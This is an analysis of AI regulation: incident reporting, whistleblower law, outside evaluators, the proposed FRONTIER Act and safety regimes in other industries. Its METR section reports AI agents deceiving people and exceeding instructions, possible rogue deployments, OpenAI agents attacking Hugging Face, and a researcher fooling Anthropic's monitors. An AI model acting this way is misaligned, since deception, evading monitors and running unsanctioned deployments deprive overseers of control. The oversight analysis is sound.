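Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission doesn't consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, although the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The state laws contain no similar assurance. Legislators could add one for near misses without protecting a company from the consequences of real harm.

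The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says California should make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and it lists how to sort that information among the choices the state still has to make. That choice matters more than the deadline, because shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have produced no extra reports about the Medicare files if the event was never reportable.

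### Who can blow the whistle in California

If a developer decides that an event isn't a reportable incident, regulators may learn of it only from an employee who disagrees. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a member of the safety team, but may not include an engineer who trains the model or an office manager who finds an alarming memo. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff.

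The act protects disclosures by a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The disclosure must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's own managers, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. These recipients do not include journalists, outside researchers, state legislators or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developer's incident reports.

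Within those limits, a developer may not punish an employee for a disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the disclosure.

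Other employees still have California's older, general whistleblower law, which protects people who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The engineer who trains Tern could therefore report a false statement to the state. But the older law would probably not help if the engineer thought Tern was dangerous and the developer had broken no rule. This gap matters a great deal at a laboratory with no revenue, because it has few duties to break.

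### New York, Europe and Washington

Kwon and Casper list New York's act as having no whistleblower protections, though according to MultiState the bill originally banned firing employees who flag risks. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law still protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more people than SB 53 does, but it wasn't written with AI companies in mind and doesn't require employers to set up an anonymous channel.

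The EU Code mentions a policy of not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The policy appears in a list of signs of a healthy company culture, and the items are joined by "and/or", so it is weaker than a direct prohibition.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a serious danger that the company has failed to address, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

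### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements also used to discourage departing employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to agree never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo, whose argument against secret development is described above, left without signing and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

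Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

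SB 53 addresses part of that complaint by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. It would not clearly outlaw the same exit agreement today, because a developer could still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, provided the agreement let covered employees report to the Attorney General and the other listed recipients. It is also uncertain whether the ban protects people after they leave, because the act refers only to employees.

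### Staff who are bound to secrecy

Almost everything an employee knows about an unreleased model is a trade secret. SB 53 overrides a confidentiality agreement when a covered employee reports to a listed recipient, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law makes clear how many documents an employee may copy. Someone who takes a whole folder of training code to prove one point could face an expensive legal dispute over whether all of it was necessary. An employee who goes to a newspaper has much less protection.

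Whistleblowers are harder to protect when the work is classified. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override the state's protection. The California Attorney General's staff may also lack the clearance to read the evidence. The employee can still report to a federal authority, but must find one that has clearance to hear the complaint and is independent enough of the project to act on it. If the whole project is secret, the employee may not know which officials know it exists, and could commit a crime by asking the wrong one.

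## Checking the reports and enforcing the duty

When no employee comes forward, someone outside the company has to check whether its reports are true. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes California's approach as "trust but verify", in which developers choose their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. So far the state relies mostly on trust. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and according to the report, California still has to strengthen the organisations that could check developers' claims.

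### What each check can find

The table lists six ways to check a developer's claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | A model nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a written report | Weak reasoning, missing evidence, wrong sums | False facts that fit together | Stays hidden |
| Questions to staff | Contradictions; how rules work in practice | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say | Comes out only if someone who knows answers honestly |
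| Internal documents | Test logs, permissions, incidents left out of the report | Anything outside the agreed files | Comes out if the files include computing records |
| Tests on the unreleased model | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | How staff use the model; behaviour it hides during tests | Stays hidden |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily practice; changes between reports | Projects kept apart from the evaluator | Probably comes out, unless the company isolates the project |
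| Inspection by the state | All of the above, with penalties for refusing or lying | Problems the inspectors lack the skill to recognise | Comes out if inspectors can demand all computing records |

Tests and documents provide different information, so neither can replace the other. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company itself, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model.

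Most of these checks start from the developer's own list of models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. That gives each assessment a clear target, but a developer makes no claims about a model it is hiding. The developer should therefore also have to claim, with a senior executive's signature, that its report lists every model above a stated size that it has trained or used. A company that left out Tern could then not defend the omission by saying it was never asked.

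An outside evaluator with access to computing records can test that claim. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of the H100 type described earlier. In a 92-day quarter, they provide about 221 million chip-hours. The developer's records show that the models in its report took 130 million and that repairs and idle time took 20 million. The other 71 million would be enough to train a model with about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws. The developer may have used them for something innocent, such as thousands of small experiments, but it has to explain the use, and the evaluator can compare the explanation with the job logs. This method fails if the developer trained the hidden model on rented chips that its records leave out. It can also miss a modified copy of a known model, which takes far less computing to produce.

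### What METR found

Much of the public evidence on how well these checks work comes from METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its risk report with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with the unredacted text. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the narrower claims weak and suspected that the model's awareness of tests had made the alignment results less reliable.

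A second review, which METR (2026) published in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

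In March, too, METR was more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a secret model have no such record. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal, METR could have relied on its own tests in May but not on public use, and it might well have rejected the company's conclusion.

The May review also did not cover every model available inside Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains in a footnote that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which had been available there since 24 February. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview by May, so METR could warn readers about it by name. If the model had still been secret, readers would have seen only that the review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and might not have guessed that a stronger one was already available internally.

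METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also from May, assessed whole companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. METR ran benchmarks, set the models eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure, and studied incidents the companies reported to it privately. Presumably it still had to rely on the companies to identify their most capable models.

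METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. They routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which they had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

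The finding about active investigations is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone has to start an investigation first. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

In the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR's David Rein worked inside the company and played the part of a misbehaving AI model. He managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do what he did. That conclusion holds only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is planning, and Anthropic had accidentally trained Mythos Preview in a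 way that could weaken that link. A reviewer with only a written description of the monitors would probably have learned none of this.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since acted on these promises to different extents.

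Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, gives the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company has given up any right to block publication and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

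So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Some evaluators get less information but can publish without approval. Others, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has therefore begun to keep its promise with one evaluator. METR's first reports under these terms will be a better test of the access than the announcement.

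OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms appear above. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk to only some staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. These limits support his view that the access falls short of Altman's promise, although OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

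Where development is secret, the most damaging term bars Transluce from sharing results about internal-only models with the public. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work badly on an unreleased model, the public may not hear of it until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does.

Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make interviews less useful.

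### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unless a law requires audits, an evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires them, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, and its annual audits don't start until 2028. Virginia has a law on independent verification organisations, but it places no requirements on developers.

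Two California bills would help create a profession of AI auditors, but as Lehane (2026) describes them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, neither would require a frontier developer, even a secretive one, to hire an auditor. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Both bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom on 9 September, when Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed them.

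The White House accord is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. SSI did not sign it. The accord may still have some legal effect. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company publicly promises outside audits but confidentially tells a state that it has none, an investigator has a reason to ask which statement was misleading.

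Auditors need funding. METR relies on donors, while Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic wrote in an October post that evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers of the joint business would still have something to lose from a damning report.

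A regulator could remove much of this conflict by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning its auditor. The auditor would then have no reason to please the company in order to be rehired. New York already plans a similar fee, which would charge large developers for the cost of its AI office.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could insist that the auditor read documents on the premises and take no copies.

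A company can comply perfectly with a vague framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks are vague. The bill would therefore make the biggest companies also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. This applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would:

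- cover the risks of internal use as well as release;
- report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the company at the same moment, so that the company could not soften the findings first;
- describe any limits that the company placed on its access;
- tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

It would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an odd standard. If a model never leaves the company, the developer may collect most of the benefits while everyone else shares the risk.

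### Fines and orders to stop

| Law or bill | Internal use | Penalty | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Covered for large developers | Civil fines | Nobody in advance |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Covered | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
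| Anthropic's draft bill | The power to halt covers "release or use" | Not described in published summaries | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

State fines are small compared with what these companies spend. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a large developer in California refused to send one quarterly summary and a court treated this as a single violation, the fine would be at most $1 million, however long the refusal lasted. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation, so a year's refusal could cost up to $365 million.

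In Europe, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model directly (including through its source code) and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. These are the strongest checking powers in any law now in force, but they work best against companies that sell products. For a laboratory with no revenue, the largest possible fine is €15 million, about 1 per cent of what the example laboratory spends in a year. An order to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. If the Act does not cover purely internal use, none of these powers applies to it.

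The American government has already forced a developer to withdraw models without a law designed for that purpose. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that made Anthropic remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The known effect was on public access, so the episode is weak evidence that officials could stop a company's own staff from using a model.

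The FRONTIER Act would settle that question. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Deliberately defying an order would be a crime. Unlike the bill's audit rules, this power would cover every frontier developer, including one with no revenue. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of such a risk, so they could not use export controls for that purpose again.

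Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend a model.

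After the export controls of June, Anthropic has good reason to want protection from hasty or political orders, and a judge can act within hours in an emergency. But a judge needs evidence, and the developer holds most of the evidence about a secret model. The draft's registered outside evaluators would help, because they would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act still suits an emergency better, because the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards.

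Other proposals are less developed. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its summary of the bill mentions neither internal use nor a power to halt a model. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which is too late to prevent them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The pause would cover secret projects, but enforcing it would require finding them.

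### What the federal bill would change for a secretive developer

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the FRONTIER Act's public registry because it would show who is working at frontier scale, and gives SSI as an example. But a developer would have to register only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. SSI has apparently sold nothing, but the bill does not define revenue, so interest alone might put SSI over the $50 million threshold. If it kept half of its reported $8 billion in funding at 4 per cent interest, it would earn $160 million a year. A company that wanted to stay off the registry would argue that interest doesn't count as revenue.

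If interest doesn't count, the earlier example laboratory, which has no sales and spends $1.5 billion a year, would be exempt from the registry, the audit and the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The federal definition of these incidents is much better than California's or New York's because it would include stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody got hurt.

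For larger companies, the bill has a drafting flaw. It penalises false statements in deployment reports, registration filings and the reports that the biggest developers file after a verifier's assessment, but not in the summaries of internal use. The general federal law against lying to an agency would fill much of the gap, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the lie was deliberate.

The bill's July text would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. For a secretive laboratory with no revenue, a stronger federal incident rule would replace the weak state ones. But California could no longer add a spending test that would bring the laboratory under the full set of duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gives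 whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

In November, Trahan was reworking the bill, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws, so California could still set stricter rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A secretive laboratory is most likely to use an unreleased model for this work. Whether the new rules would cover SSI depends on whether Trahan keeps the revenue test.

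None of these federal proposals was law at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, had released only an outline of their own bill. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers but not the White House.

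Even if the bill passed, audits would not start quickly. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would write the rules and license the verifiers. Large developers would have a year from enactment before their first audit was due. If the new Congress passed the bill in 2027, federal audits would begin in 2028, the same year as those in Illinois.

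## How dangerous industries report to regulators

Many companies already have to tell the government about dangerous work that they hide from rivals and criminals. The four regimes below are all older than any AI law. Unlike the state AI laws, three of them require the operator to get the government's permission before starting the dangerous work, or at least to give officials time to object.

### Nuclear power

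Nobody in the United States may run a civilian reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. This applies even to operators that sell nothing, so a university needs a licence for a small research reactor. A company needs permission to build a nuclear power station as well as to operate it.

The applicant submits a safety analysis that describes the plant, analyzes possible accidents and explains how the design would handle each one. It also submits operating limits, an emergency plan and a site security plan. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission question the applicant, a committee of outside experts reviews major applications, and members of the public can request a hearing.

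Once a nuclear plant is running, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work there full time. The commission's rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector has arrived. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have similar access, but Anthropic can withdraw it.

Nuclear inspectors on site can walk into the control room and read the instruments, so they do have what Kwon and Casper call "real-time access to monitoring data". NRC headquarters gets an automatic feed of plant data only after the operator declares an emergency.

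Nuclear plant operators must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours of various events, depending on their severity, and usually send a written report within 60 days. An event can be reportable even if it did no damage, for example if it could have stopped a safety system from working. In California, by contrast, an AI developer would usually not have to report an event until somebody was hurt.

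The public can read most inspection and event reports. The NRC withholds trade secrets, and a legal category called safeguards information protects details of guards, alarms and weaknesses. This information isn't classified, but readers need a background check and a reason to see it. The NRC stages mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. It generally tells the public whether a security inspection found a problem, without describing it.

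The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke the licence of an operator that refuses to cooperate. It can also impose fines of more than $300,000 a day for each violation, or order a plant to shut. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

Inspectors on site can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had developed over years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. The owner later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and agreed to pay $28 million. An AI evaluator working on site at a developer could be misled in the same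 way.

(President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules in May 2025, so some of these details may change.)

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the fires it started destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed communication failures and weak management control, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1990). He also found that more people in the accommodation block might have survived if somebody had told them to escape by any means they could.

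Cullen's first recommendation was to require every operator to submit a safety case for each installation. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, records that the first regulations took effect in May 1993. The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*.

The operator must first notify the regulator of a planned production platform, early enough to change the design in response to the regulator's comments. It must then submit the safety case at least six months before operation, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period, and it may not start operating until the regulator accepts the case. While the operator is preparing the case, the regulator can demand any document it considers relevant. An AI law could give a regulator a similar power during a training run.

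The safety case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. An independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends, including computer programs. The verifier can't check anything it has been responsible for. But it reports to the operator, which sets the criteria for choosing it, so the regulator still has to do its own checks.

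Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the operator must follow the procedures in it, and failing to do so can be a crime. The operator must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years. A material change needs fresh acceptance, normally after three months' notice. According to official guidance passed on by OEUK, the industry's trade body, a material change is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the case. It can be a change of management as well as of equipment. The operator decides whether a change is material, which can be difficult, and OEUK encourages companies to consult HSE.

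Operators keep a copy of the safety case on the platform but don't normally publish it. If the regulator suspends a safety case, the platform must stop operating. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it thinks the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient.

It is hard to show how much this reduced accidents. Researchers led by Aberdeen University found "very little" earlier empirical evidence, Energy Voice reports. In their own study, they found that oil and gas leaks fell by an average of 3.2 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for factors such as the age and type of installation. That is a fall of about 40 per cent over the whole period.

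The researchers attribute the fall to the safety case regime, but other explanations are possible. The rules covered the whole British industry, so there was no comparable group of British platforms without safety cases. The figures also start after the regulations took effect. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes a separate HSE campaign, which ran for part of the period and set targets for reducing the more serious leaks.

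Companies may also have reported selectively. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued in Times Higher Education that goal-setting rules left companies too much discretion. He said he had evidence that they were "massaging" injury statistics. A large gas leak is probably harder to disguise than an injury, so his charge casts less doubt on the Aberdeen result. The regime probably helped, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the 40 per cent it caused. Leaks are also only a warning sign, and disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them.

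### New medicines

An American company must file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives an unapproved medicine to a person. The application includes the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, the trial plan and information about the doctors running the trial.

The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial can begin, provided an ethics board has approved it. If the FDA thinks the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or the file has too little information to judge the risk, it can impose a "clinical hold", which prevents a trial from starting or stops one already under way. During the trial, the company must report within seven days any unexpected, life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days any other serious, unexpected reaction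 that it may have caused.

The FDA won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. Federal law requires many later trials to appear in a public register but exempts the earliest safety trials. A regulator can therefore know about a product, and have the power to stop its testing, while rivals know nothing about it. This is probably the most useful of the four precedents for an unreleased AI model.

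The FDA relies heavily on documents to check companies' applications. In 2007 a government inspector general estimated that the agency had inspected only about 1 per cent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Lying in an application is a crime, but the FDA has to detect it.

Kwon and Casper cite drug trials as a case where regulators see risks before a product reaches the market. This is true of tests on people, but a company can usually invent a drug and test it on animals for years without filing anything with the FDA. A secretive AI developer could argue that its internal use is equivalent to this laboratory stage. The comparison is weak because a drug in a laboratory can't rewrite the laboratory's software or break into another company, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

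Stix and colleagues looked for industries where American regulators control research as well as sales, and the official rules support some of their examples better than others.

- **Dangerous germs and toxins.** A laboratory must register with the government before it may possess agents such as the Ebola virus, whatever it plans to do with them. It submits plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and goes through a security assessment by the Attorney General.
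- **New chemicals.** A company doing research with small quantities doesn't have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but must assess the health risks and warn the people exposed. To test the market, it has to persuade the EPA that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. It also states the largest quantity it will make and how many people will be exposed.
- **New pesticides.** Stix and colleagues write that testing can't begin without an EPA permit. This is too strong, since the EPA's rules presume that laboratory tests and most field trials on ten acres or less don't need one.

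The rule on germs is the best precedent for a duty that starts with possession. Such a duty would suit model weights because thieves can take them before anyone uses the model. The chemical rules offer a possible way to limit internal use. A developer could tell the regulator how many staff may use a model and how many copies it will allow, and ask before exceeding either number.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

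Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, companies have reported to their own governments, which send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The duty to report depends on the type and quantity of chemical. A site must declare more than one tonne a year of thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas, or 30 tonnes of phosgene, a raw material for plastics. The declaration gives the site, the chemical, the approximate quantities and the purpose, but not the company's recipe.

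OPCW inspectors visit some declared industrial sites each year, usually with two to five days' notice, and compare the declaration with the company's records and equipment. The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at almost any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Managed access developed mainly for these inspections, because they could take foreign inspectors into a military base or a rival's factory.

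The host government and the inspectors negotiate what the team will see. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- admit only certain members of the team to a sensitive area.

A host that restricts inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part breaks no rule. Suppose inspectors suspect that a company makes nerve agent in a vat it uses for a secret dye. The company can cover the control panel and let them test a sample only for banned chemicals. If the test finds none, the inspectors learn that the vat contains no nerve agent without finding out how the company makes the dye.

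The public sees very little, because the OPCW publishes totals and keeps companies' declarations confidential. A company that refuses inspectors may face a warrant and fines under national law. A state that breaks the rules can lose rights within the organisation. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Syria's declarations had contained gaps for years, which shows how much routine inspection depends on a truthful list of sites.

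The challenge inspection, the strongest part of the regime, was meant to solve that problem, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. American law also lets the President refuse one on national security grounds.

An inspector could still use managed access at an AI developer. She could check the developer's declared chip-hours against randomly chosen job logs, with the code redacted. She could also run a fixed hacking test on Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, and record only whether it passed. Managed access would work less well for questions about how a model was trained. A chemist can test for a nerve agent without learning the recipe, but an inspector who wants to know whether training rewarded deception may have to read the files the company wants to hide.

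### The Nimrod safety case

A long, expensive and formally approved safety case can still miss a fatal danger. On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, collected low in the fuselage and touched equipment heated by a hot-air duct. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

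*The Nimrod Review* (2009) was an independent investigation led by Charles Haddon-Cave. His summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Work on the safety case should have revealed it. Three organisations worked on the case between 2001 and 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

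BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases but left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230, listed as H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open.

QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and hadn't read the reports carefully either. The team then had to deal with the open hazards itself, and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

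Almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence was also going through deep cuts and reorganisation. Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have prevented the loss. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised.

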